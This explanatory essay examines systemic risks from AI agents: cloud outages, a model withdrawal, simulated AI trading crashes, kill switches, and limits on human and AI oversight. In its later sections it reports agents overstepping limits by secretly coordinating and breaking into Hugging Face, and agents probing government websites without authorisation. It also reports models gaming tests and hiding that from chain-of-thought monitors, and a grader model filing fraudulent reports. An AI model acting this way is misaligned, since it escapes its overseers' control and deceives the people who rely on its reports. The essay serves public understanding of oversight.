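Other programs find Amazon's DynamoDB database through an automatically updated list of internet addresses. To make the updates reliable, Amazon ran several independent copies of the updating program. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a newer list with an old one. Another copy then deleted that list while clearing out old ones. This left no addresses, and the updating program could not correct the error, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

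The database was unreachable for nearly three hours. Amazon's systems for starting new virtual servers depended on it, and they were so overloaded when it came back that most services didn't recover until more than 14 hours after the fault began. Snapchat, Signal, several British banks and the AI company Perplexity had problems. The extra copies that Amazon ran for safety had made the fault possible, which is the kind of interaction Perrow warned about.

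### What users lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn

A supplier can also withdraw a model that works. The US order of June 12, 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off access for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return to July 1, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that the government had relaxed its controls (Fortune (2026)). Americans lost access as well as foreigners because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

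The cause of the withdrawal was small compared with the effect. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused when researchers at Amazon asked it to review some code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. By its account, the dangerous capability that led to the withdrawal was already available elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this.

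Most businesses probably lost little. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built it into their products. Anthropic's older models were still available. Security teams had more to complain about, and about 100 specialists signed an open letter saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". *Agentic AI重构全球金融基础设施* (杨 and 安, 2026) claims that financial firms in emerging markets lost their advanced AI defences while some large American firms kept theirs. That conflicts with Anthropic's statement at the time that it was disabling both models for all customers, although some American organisations did get Mythos 5 back after June 26, before foreign partners.

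When the model returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a substitute model may use tools differently or refuse a step halfway through a task. Gartner advised companies to pause any work that could not tolerate such changes. A withdrawal would do far more harm to companies that had spent a year building agents around one model. Forrester notes that moving to a European or Chinese supplier wouldn't remove the danger, because another government could then cut them off.

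### A simulation of AI wealth management

Savers who use AI agents may face both risks at once, because the agents can share a supplier and follow similar rules for limiting losses. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) built a simulated market to test which matters more for a market-wide fall.

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market of 20 large American companies' shares by reshuffling 8,312 days of their real returns, from 1990 to 2022, in blocks of about 20 days to produce new histories. Agents manage between 1% and 15% of the market, with 5% as the main case. When they sell, the price falls in proportion to the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much doubles the fall. The effect fades as other buyers arrive. In normal trading, the agents replace their holdings about once a year, close to the rate for American households.

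Each agent's view of which shares will do well comes partly from its model, partly from the client's circumstances and partly from recent returns. Kohli used the effective-number formula to estimate that the agents' views are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients the agents serve. The estimate combines a usage survey that gave the largest chatbot supplier 80.5% of the market in September 2026 with the finding by Ross and colleagues that about half of the variation in models' trading is common to all of them. The 80.5% is hard to reconcile with the French competition authority's evidence that ChatGPT had lost its majority, but the result depends little on that figure. The number is 2.7 with the more even shares found among business customers, and only 3.5 with an unlimited number of equal suppliers.

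Half of the agents also follow an automatic rule that limits volatility, a measure of how widely prices swing. For example, an agent may normally keep 60% of a client's money in shares, with a volatility limit of 12%. If turbulence raises the portfolio's volatility to 16%, the agent cuts the shares to 45% (60% × 12/16). Agents with this rule measure volatility from the same prices, so they tend to sell on the same day. Under a second automatic rule, 30% of agents halve a client's shares after a loss of more than 15%. Clients also talk to their agents more after large market moves, which prompts more trading.

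Such selling can trigger more selling. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further k%, an initial 1% fall grows to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) per cent, which is 1.25% when k is 0.2 and 5% when k is 0.8. In Kohli's main simulations, k stayed small because each extra sale moved the price less than the one before. Most of the damage therefore came from agents selling at the same time, rather than from a runaway spiral.

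### How much the agents add to a crash

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days. The tail loss, the fall exceeded only 1% of the time, was 0.62% of the market's value when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Kohli also simulated a robo-adviser, an older type of automated service, with identical views. It reviewed each client's portfolio every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients. The AI agents' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times larger than the robo-adviser's.

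That range is less precise than it looks. In the main case the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so the true ratio could be barely above 1. The direction is easier to believe because it was the same at every level of adoption.

The agents' effect was concentrated in fast crashes, so ordinary statistics would not reveal the problem. The market's yearly volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of it. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, shares fell 8.6 percentage points more than the 39.7% they fell without agents. In the slower 2008 crash, the low point was 1.5 points shallower with agents, because they sold early and began buying back before the bottom.

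Tail losses did not rise when more agents used the same supplier. An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it. Agents with the same views therefore buy the same companies' shares without selling the market as a whole, whereas the automatic rules make them sell everything.

This finding depends partly on Kohli's setup, in which the agents' views are mostly about which shares to hold. Real models might all decide to get out of shares altogether. Kohli tested something close to this by feeding agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. When the information reached only the dominant supplier, which served about 80% of the agents, the market fell by up to 1.05%. When it reached one of ten equal suppliers, the market fell by 0.19%. Having many suppliers therefore does protect a market against an error at one of them, but not against false information that reaches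 them all.

### Which remedies worked in the simulation

Kohli reran the same simulated markets with one change at a time:

| Change | Effect on tail losses |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten suppliers | No measurable change |
| Add a large random element to each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Give agents different settings for their risk rules | 52% smaller |
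| Cap agents' trading at 10% of daily volume once it passes 20% | 35% smaller |
| Combine the last three | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it cut tail losses by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried. The cap restricted trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two changes, because they had already spread out the selling.

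The best remedy depends on the rule. When every agent had a volatility limit, giving them different settings cut tail losses by 65%. Slower trading worked better for rules that sell after a loss. Both remedies still let each client limit risk, but some clients would sell later than others, and in a real crash those clients might object to the slower setting.

Monitoring how much the agents trade would give a better warning than counting suppliers. Across 240 simulated markets, an index based on the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses, while supplier concentration explained none. Platforms could report the totals without revealing any client's trades by adding random noise, which has little effect on the totals when there are millions of clients.

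All these results come from a simulation whose agents are formulas, not language models. The simulated market has no bonds or shares in small companies, whose prices usually react more to large sales. It also has no investors who try to profit from the agents' selling. They might limit the fall by buying at low prices or worsen it by selling first. Kohli's results are a good reason to examine automatic selling rules as well as market shares, but the 63% is not a forecast for a real market.

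### Speculators that learn to exploit trends

Trading agents can also learn to act together without being given a common rule. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which learning algorithms trade as speculators with some information about a share's true value. Each algorithm keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every situation, and updates it after each trade.

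*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises the first experiment, in which the speculators often learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits. When prices contained little random noise, they held back because each had learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and lead the others to trade aggressively in return. When there was a lot of noise, they held back because of a few bad early experiences, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

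The second experiment used algorithms that could plan ahead, in a market with investors who buy whatever has been rising. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes how the speculators profited from them. If a share's true value rises from 100 to 110, for example, the speculators might keep buying until the price reaches 120. The trend-followers join in, the speculators sell to them, and the price returns to 110. A trend-follower who bought at 120 has lost 10. (These prices are invented.)

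AI-advised savers could be among the victims. Kohli cites research in which language models' forecasts followed recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did. Kohli's remedies might not help these savers much, since the speculators don't rely on shared risk rules.

Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm can't distinguish an experiment from a real market. But the rest of a real market would differ from the simulation. The simulated investors who could bet against a bubble have limited funds, and real trend-followers may stop following trends after losing money a few times. The experiments show that algorithms can learn this kind of manipulation, but not that any have done so with real money.

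### Whether automation also speeds recovery

Defenders of automation can reply that machines notice and contain faults much faster than people, and the flash crash supports them. The E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts, and the exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, before any human supervisor could have stepped in. When the market reopened, the price rose by more than 40 points, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange.

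CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29, ten days after the crash. At Amazon, the program that should have corrected the address list was part of the fault. The exchange's pause, by contrast, worked because it was simple and did not depend on the traders' programs.

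AI agents might do better than these older systems, because they can investigate a fault that no programmer foresaw. They already help companies repair security flaws in weeks, when such repairs would once have taken much longer. But if a company's repair agent uses the same model as the agents it repairs, a withdrawal like that of Fable 5 would disable them all at once.

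## Circuit breakers, stress tests and fallbacks

The five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash was triggered by a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses activity when a price or quantity crosses a set limit. Regulators are now considering whether AI agents need similar limits, and what people would fall back on if the agents or the systems they depend on stopped.

The main official statement is *Agents of change* (2026), a speech that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave on June 30. She argued that supervisors must now ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what firms' models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She raised kill switches only as a topic for research, along with building public policy aims into agents' objectives. The idea made headlines, such as Computer Weekly's *Bank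 of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, but the Bank has not adopted a market-wide switch for AI trading.

Several of the other measures already exist, though mostly not for AI agents:

| Measure | What triggers it | Who holds the authority | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pause | A price passes a published limit | The exchange, automatically | In use for all trading |
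| A firm's own kill switch | Faulty orders | The firm | Required for algorithmic trading in the EU and Britain |
| Market-wide switch for AI trading | Undecided | Undecided | The Bank is exploring the idea |
| Stress test of many firms | The Bank schedules it | The Bank | In use; simulations with AI agents have begun |
| Separate spare systems | A bank's core systems fail | The bank that owns them | The Bank is considering whether to require more |
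| One bank covering for another | A bank can't operate | Undecided in Britain | The Bank is considering it; Ukraine launched a scheme in 2022 |
| Staggered execution | Agents want to trade a lot at once | The agents' supplier, or a regulator if the law allowed | Tested in simulation |
| Joint audit of models | A supervisor or group of firms starts one | Nobody yet | Experts have suggested voluntary reporting |

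### A trading pause from trigger to restart

American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20% they close for the day. (The first two limits don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.)

Suppose a fund that follows a share index closed at 100 yesterday, and its exchange has the same 7% limit. At 11:02 a false report that a large bank has failed reaches thousands of AI agents, and they start selling. By 11:09 the price is 93, and the exchange's software automatically halts trading. Agents can still enter and cancel orders. Over the next 15 minutes the bank denies the report, and investors who had been watching enter orders to buy.

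At 11:24 the exchange restarts trading with an auction. For each possible price, its software counts how many units buyers would take and how many sellers would give up, and it picks the price at which the most units change hands:

| Price | Units buyers would take | Units sellers would give up | Units that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 94 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
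| 95 | 6,000 | 6,500 | 6,000 |
| 96 | 3,500 | 8,000 | 3,500 |

Trading resumes at 95. If the report had been true, fewer buyers would have turned up and the auction might have settled at 89. A pause can't and shouldn't prevent a fall that the news justifies.

The 15-minute pause suits people, who need time to read and think. An AI agent that comes back with the same model, instructions and news will probably send the same order. The pause helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as a correction, new buyers or new instructions from the agents' owners. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a February meeting of the Bank's forum of experts from finance, technology and universities, whose views are not official policy. Members discussed how agents may speed up decisions so much that circuit breakers and kill switches struggle to keep up.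 Some also asked whether any of this was new compared with older trading programs.

### Selling early and selling elsewhere

Suppose the price is 94, a circuit breaker halts trading at 93, and an agent has to raise cash for a client by 11:15. A halt would prevent the agent from selling until 11:24, so it sells now. Other agents in the same position do the same, and together they push the price to 93. Economists call this the magnet effect. AI agents could make it stronger, since the limit is public and every agent can calculate how close it is.

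China's stock exchanges tried a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, 2016, prices fell 5% in the first 15 minutes, then reached the 7% limit within minutes of the restart. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four days of trading. Investors were also worried about the currency and the economy, so the rule wasn't the only cause of the fall. But the two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six or seven in the United States, so anyone who still held shares after the first pause had good reason to sell quickly.

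When one exchange pauses trading, agents can also trade on another. Suppose a small platform with no pause normally handles a tenth of the trading in the fund. When the main exchange stops at 93, agents with accounts at both send their sell orders to the platform, which has few buyers, and the price there drops to 86. Buyers on the main exchange see 86 and lower their bids, so trading restarts at a lower price than if both had stopped. Something similar may have happened in May 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while rival exchanges carried on, though people disagreed about whether this deepened the falls.

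The American limits now cover all of the country's share exchanges, so traders cannot avoid them by switching from one exchange to another. Foreign platforms and digital tokens that track share prices are harder to include, and an agent with the right accounts can switch to them in seconds.

Staggered execution spreads large trades over hours or days instead of halting trading completely, and it cut losses in Kohli's simulated markets. But if agents must spread their sales over five days, a speculator who knows this and sees the first day's sales can sell ahead of the rest.

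### Kill switches that stop too much or too little

A kill switch lets an authorised person stop a system regardless of price movements. A trading firm's switch cancels its open orders, but it doesn't undo trades. Suppose an agent has bought 10 million euros' worth of bonds and is about to sell futures to protect the firm against a fall. If the firm stops the agent before it sells the futures and bonds then drop 2%, the firm loses 200,000 euros. So someone has to be able to finish or reverse what the agent was doing.

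Stopping payments is riskier. In February, members of the Bank's forum worried that a switch that shut off one system could hold up payments across the financial system. If bank A owes bank B 50 million euros, B needs that money to pay C, and C needs it to pay A, then a switch that blocks A's payments leaves all three stuck, though only A had a fault. A switch that stops new trades but lets through payments already due would do less damage. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted a switch without waiting for new rules, which makes it more urgent to decide what such a switch would leave running.

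Some of the agents may not belong to financial firms. If thousands of people's personal agents read the same rumour and move their savings out of a bank, the bank can't switch the agents off. It can refuse to let agents into customers' accounts, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) mentions that some institutions have restricted such access. But suddenly blocking withdrawals makes a bank look in trouble, which could make the run worse. According to the forum's June minutes, one member thought that agents which actively drive customers' behaviour would need stronger controls, including kill switches. Presumably the companies that supply the agents, few of which are banks, would have to operate the switches.

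### Testing many firms together

An ordinary stress test checks whether one firm would survive a shock. It can't show what happens when every firm reacts at once, so the Bank has also run tests in several rounds. Suppose 40 funds each plan to sell 100 million euros' worth of government bonds in a crisis, and each assumes that banks will buy them. The plans add up to 4 billion euros, but the banks intend to buy only 2.5 billion, a shortfall of 1.5 billion that no firm could have found by testing itself. In the next round, the organisers tell everyone that prices have fallen further than expected, and the firms revise their plans.

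The organisers could test AI agents directly instead of asking managers what they would do. The Bank is trying this with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) places agents built on language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare them with simpler rule-based agents, look for what makes the agents act alike, and test ways to change their behaviour. The project began in June and has not yet reported results. The results are hard to predict, because an agent that trusts its own information over the trend would herd less than many people do, while an agent told to maximise profit may follow the crowd whenever that is profitable.

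Language models are harder to stress-test than older trading programs because they may be able to tell an experiment from a real market, which Goldstein said algorithms can't do. Some AI models behave differently when tested, as Breeden acknowledged, so agents that trade steadily in a simulated crash might not do so in a real one.

Joint audits look for slower problems. Suppose eight banks use agents to assess business loans, and each agent wrongly rejects 2% of sound companies, a rate each bank might accept. If the banks gave their agents the same 1,000 applications from sound companies, they might find that all eight reject the same 20, which then can't borrow from any of them. According to the forum's June minutes, correlated errors may become apparent only when someone compares firms. The forum's members suggested that firms report their systems' outputs voluntarily. But a bank whose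 agent performs badly has little reason to volunteer, and banks would need either permission to share customers' data or invented applications.

### Parliament's complaint and the Bank's answer

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that AI did not yet threaten the financial system as a whole. "I think our job at the moment is to monitor," he said, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In January 2026 the MPs criticised this as a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly.

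The Bank disagreed in a letter published in April, pointing to its scenario analysis and its planned tests of herding (Bruce, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The MPs' chair, Meg Hillier, partly accepted this but called it inexplicable that the Treasury had not used its powers to designate outside suppliers that the financial system relies on, such as cloud companies. Regulators can oversee these suppliers once they are designated. A minister said the government expected to make its first decisions on designation during 2026.

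The complaint is more convincing about suppliers than about trading. Banks already depend on a few cloud companies, whereas Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter reports on an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct. Of the firms that answered in full, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These percentages count every firm equally, so one large firm could still matter a great deal.

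The Bank's tone has since become firmer. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. The Financial Policy Committee now wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. The same week, the FCA published guidance on when an agent product needs authorisation and how firms should keep their platforms running (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

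International work also focuses mostly on what each firm should do. In June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but can't bind them, opened a consultation on good practice in adopting AI. The resulting 12 practices include management oversight, model governance, testing and incidents, according to Business Quarter. They should make individual failures rarer, but eight well-run banks could follow all of them and still reject the same 20 companies.

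### Spare systems and borrowed banks

Breeden was more worried about cyber attacks than about trading, and asked whether important firms should have completely separate systems to switch to. A spare system helps much less if it can fail for the same reason as the main one. Suppose a bank's main system fails on one day in 1,000, and so does its spare. If their failures are unrelated, both are down on one day in a million. But if half of the main system's failures have a cause that also hits the spare, such as a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, both are down on about one day in 2,000, which is only about half as often as the main system alone.

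After an attack, a bank may not be able to trust either system. It would then have to rebuild from "bare metal", which means wiping the machines and reinstalling everything from copies that the intruder couldn't have altered. For a company that has lost access to its agents' model, the equivalent is another developer's model that it has already tested, or a simple program with fixed rules. (The economist Markus Brunnermeier proposes a human fallback.)

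Another bank could also take over basic services. In Ukraine's Power Banking scheme, banks kept a shared network of branches open during wartime blackouts. In a cyber attack, the other bank would have electricity but might not know the customers' balances. If bank A is down, bank B could let A's customers withdraw up to 100 euros a day against a copy of the previous night's balances. Some customers will already have spent the money, but the limit keeps the losses small, and A repays B later. If a million people withdraw the full amount, B needs 100 million euros in cash a day. B also needs a copy of A's records in advance, which thieves could steal.

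Breeden called these "big questions" and announced no requirements. The Bank already stress-tests firms' resilience to cyber attacks, and an industry group coordinates the response when several firms are hit at once. Before anyone writes a rule, the stress test and the industry group could show which banks can help one another.

### Beyond finance

In finance, macroprudential rules protect the stability of the whole system rather than single firms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes similar rules for the AI systems that leading developers use internally. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to specialist teams with prepared responses. An alarm would go off if, for instance, the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two companies within one reporting period. Developers would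 also write shutdown plans, as large banks do.

Each model would get a score for how much damage it could do. The score is the computing power used to train the model, multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, with the last two rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05 scores 4. If connecting the model to most of the developer's internal systems raises its reach to 0.5, the score becomes 40, and the developer would have to isolate it more strictly, release it more slowly or pay for more independent audits. Poorly tested models and those that behave erratically under pressure would also face tighter controls.

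This gives the regulator a number, but a much worse one than a share price. Thousands of traders with money at stake set a share price, while the developer supplies most of the inputs to this score and would prefer it to be low. Banks had the same incentive when they estimated their own risks. International rules now stop a bank's own estimate from falling below 72.5% of the standard formula's result, and Mehta would use standard tables in much the same way.

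The scale is also flawed because Mehta measures autonomy against the most autonomous system so far. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous, the autonomy rating of the model in the example drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and its score from 40 to 20, though it is as dangerous as before. If competition made every system more autonomous, that part of the scores could stay the same. However, Mehta adds separate alarms for tests of dangerous capabilities, which would catch some of these cases.

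The comparison with banking also fails once an alarm has been raised. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of cash, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a harmful AI system that has spread. There is no auction either to show when it is safe to restart. Mehta concedes that no such remedy exists and that ratios and thresholds could give false assurance, and wants to try the proposed system out in exercises first.

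Simpler limits could work wherever someone already measures the relevant activity. A software company could stop its agents if they delete more than 1,000 files in a minute, and a shop could pause agents' orders when they reach ten times the usual rate. Neither limit needs a common price or a national supervisor. But nobody would learn from these limits that the same fault was appearing at 500 companies, and they suit only activities that can safely stop. A shop can tolerate losing an hour's orders, but a hospital that pauses the agent assigning its ambulances needs someone to take over at once.

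### Who holds the switch

Whoever holds a central switch can stop everyone else, much as the American order in June cut off every user of Fable 5. Mehta treats the regulator as a possible threat because it could use safety reports for surveillance, demand hidden access to models or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. Criminals or a hostile state could also try to steal control of the switch. Even an automatic rule can be abused, because a trader who has bet on a fall in prices could sell just enough to set off a pause.

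Mehta's remedies are mostly legal. The law would define how the coordinator may use the reports, and developers would not have to hand over the models themselves. A board with seats for companies and civil society would oversee the coordinator, courts could review its decisions, and its powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them. These remedies are sensible but slow. A court can't restore a lost day of trading, and a government that ignores the limits will have used the switch before a judge hears the case.

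The exchanges' pause helps more in the moment because it follows a published rule, so nobody can use it against one firm, and because it ends automatically after 15 minutes. A switch for AI agents could likewise expire within an hour unless several keyholders from different institutions agreed to extend it.

Regulators could also leave the switches with the firms and have only the power to order their use. An intruder at the regulator could then send a false order, but firms could check it before they obeyed. This arrangement would be less reliable, however. If 30 firms each have a 90% chance of stopping in time, 27 will do so on average, but the chance that all 30 do is only 4%. Stopping 27 would probably slow a market crash, but it would not stop a program that could copy itself from any firm still running.

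## Whether people can supervise agents at their speed and number

A kill switch is useful only if someone notices in time that an agent has gone wrong. The critics' fourth claim is that people often won't, because agents act too fast and there are too many of them.

Proposals for supervising agents differ in what people would do. Some would require a person to approve an action before it happens, and would limit the number of agents to what people can follow. Others would have AI systems watch the agents and people handle the exceptions. A looser approach is to judge agents by their results without following each action.

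### Approving every action

Tom Davenport, a management scholar who co-wrote an early book on AI agents, wants people to stay in the loop. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that they can do so only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that governments should outlaw large swarms. His best-known example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

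Davenport cites no study for the limit of ten agents per person, but simple arithmetic supports a low limit. Suppose each agent takes 60 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each action. Checking one agent's work for an hour then takes half an hour, so a person working without a break can check two agents, and a company with 1,000 agents needs 500 people to check them. Someone in charge of ten such agents would have six seconds per action, so even Davenport's limit works only if the agents are slower or the checks are very quick.

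Some people already work at about that pace. In *the human is the new bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with five to twenty agents at once, each of which finishes in a couple of minutes and then needs a decision. Twenty agents that each finish in two minutes would together need a decision every six seconds. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Addy Osmani similarly complains that a person can supervise more agents than they can understand, and that the gap grows with every piece of work they let through.

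Limiting the number of agents is a poor solution, though. One agent that takes 600 actions an hour is as hard to follow as ten that take 60 each. A limit of ten would also have ruled out Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where a computer did all the checking. It would make more sense to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. If those are 2% of the 60,000 actions, ten people can check them all. But somebody has to list the risky actions in advance, and agents can do harm through a series of steps that each look safe.

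Requiring human approval also removes part of the reason for using agents. MIT Sloan reports Davenport's view that companies will keep some people in the loop and that this undermines the promised gain in productivity. He accepted this loss in an earlier essay, *We're Screwed If We Don't Stay in the Agentic AI Loop*, which argued that agents working with people would be a little less efficient but more accurate and flexible. However, some activities can't wait for approval. Thirty seconds is a long time in a financial market, and members of the Bank of England's expert forum doubted that even kill switches could keep up there.

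Checking a random sample after the fact takes fewer people. If reviewers check 1% of the 60,000 actions, five people are enough. But if ten of the 60,000 are bad, the chance that the sample includes any of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. To raise that to 95%, the company would have to check 26% of all actions, which takes 130 people. Sampling works much better for common faults. If 1,000 of the actions are bad, a 1% sample will almost certainly include some.

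### How often people miss errors in front of them

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise a bad action when they see it. Often they don't, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to overlook problems it hasn't pointed out. (The EU's AI Act mentions it by name in its rules on human oversight.)

Qazi, Ali and colleagues measured automation bias in a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% on a marking scheme for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who got sound advice, so the training evidently wasn't enough to protect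 them. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average loss of 11.6 points.

Experience seems to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

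People also follow biased advice on questions of fairness. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI that favoured applicants of certain races. When the bias was severe, people went along with the AI about 90% of the time. Without the AI's suggestions, they chose white and non-white applicants about equally often.

These experiments tested single decisions by people who knew they were responsible for them and had time to think. Someone who approves agents' actions all afternoon has less time and sees mostly harmless actions, so they will probably do worse. But many bad actions by agents, such as deleting the wrong folder, are easier to recognise than a subtle tumour, provided the person actually looks.

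### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers may also get worse over time because they stop doing the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators to take over only when something unusual happens, so they have had little practice when they need the most skill.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI. But the study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop.

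A randomised experiment by Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin avoids that problem, but it measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost skills they already had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most.

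Companies may also stop hiring the people who would have become good reviewers. Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did in his time. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) asks what this would mean for the junior staff who learn by doing that work. If the ten who remain are all experienced, supervision might improve for some years, but it would suffer once they retire because few people would have had the practice needed to replace them.

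### Letting AI watch the agents

AI monitors can read everything that agents do, which people can't. Suppose a monitor reads all 60,000 actions and flags nine of the ten bad ones, but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That makes about 609 flags an hour, enough work for five people:

| What people check | Checks per hour | People needed | Bad actions they see, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
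| Every action | 60,000 | 500 | 10 |
| A random 26% | 15,600 | 130 | 2.6 on average |
| A random 1% | 600 | 5 | 0.1 on average |
| Whatever the monitor flags | 609 | 5 | 9 |

The monitor makes the same five people about 90 times as effective. But 600 of the 609 flags are false alarms, and people who search for something rare tend to miss it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking people to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who also missed 30% would recognise about six of the nine bad actions.

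The monitor may miss more than one in ten, especially if it uses the same model as the agents and so shares their errors. How much it catches also depends on whether it can read the reasoning that many agents write out before they act (their "chain of thought"). Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another that was learning to program and sometimes cheated, for instance by making a test pass without writing working code. The monitor caught about 60% of the cheating when it saw only the actions, and 95% when it also read the reasoning.

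They then tried to stop the cheating by penalising the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor no longer caught it. Training can also encourage cheating that goes unnoticed. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards successful attempts and makes the agent more likely to repeat them. If the program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks rewarding cheats in this way may have led to the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

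Monitors can misbehave too. On October 6, a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. Davenport cites researchers at Google DeepMind who expect agents to monitor one another in large groups but admit that nobody has worked out how. He concludes that people must do the monitoring, but that doesn't follow, because people can't check 60,000 actions an hour either. These problems are still a good reason not to rely on untested monitors. A company could test them by inserting known bad actions among the agents' actions and counting how many the monitor and the reviewers catch.

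### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used American government websites in ways it had not expected. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that the incidents involved two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data. The agents had read only public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's passwords or changed its data. But *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that the access was unauthorised and happened over the summer without the company's knowledge.

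Görgen credits the laboratory Transluce with the discovery, whereas NPR credits a review that OpenAI was already carrying out. Transluce found further activity, some of which it couldn't clearly trace to OpenAI. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national archives. Both failed, and the researchers found no case in which agents had obtained anything that wasn't public.

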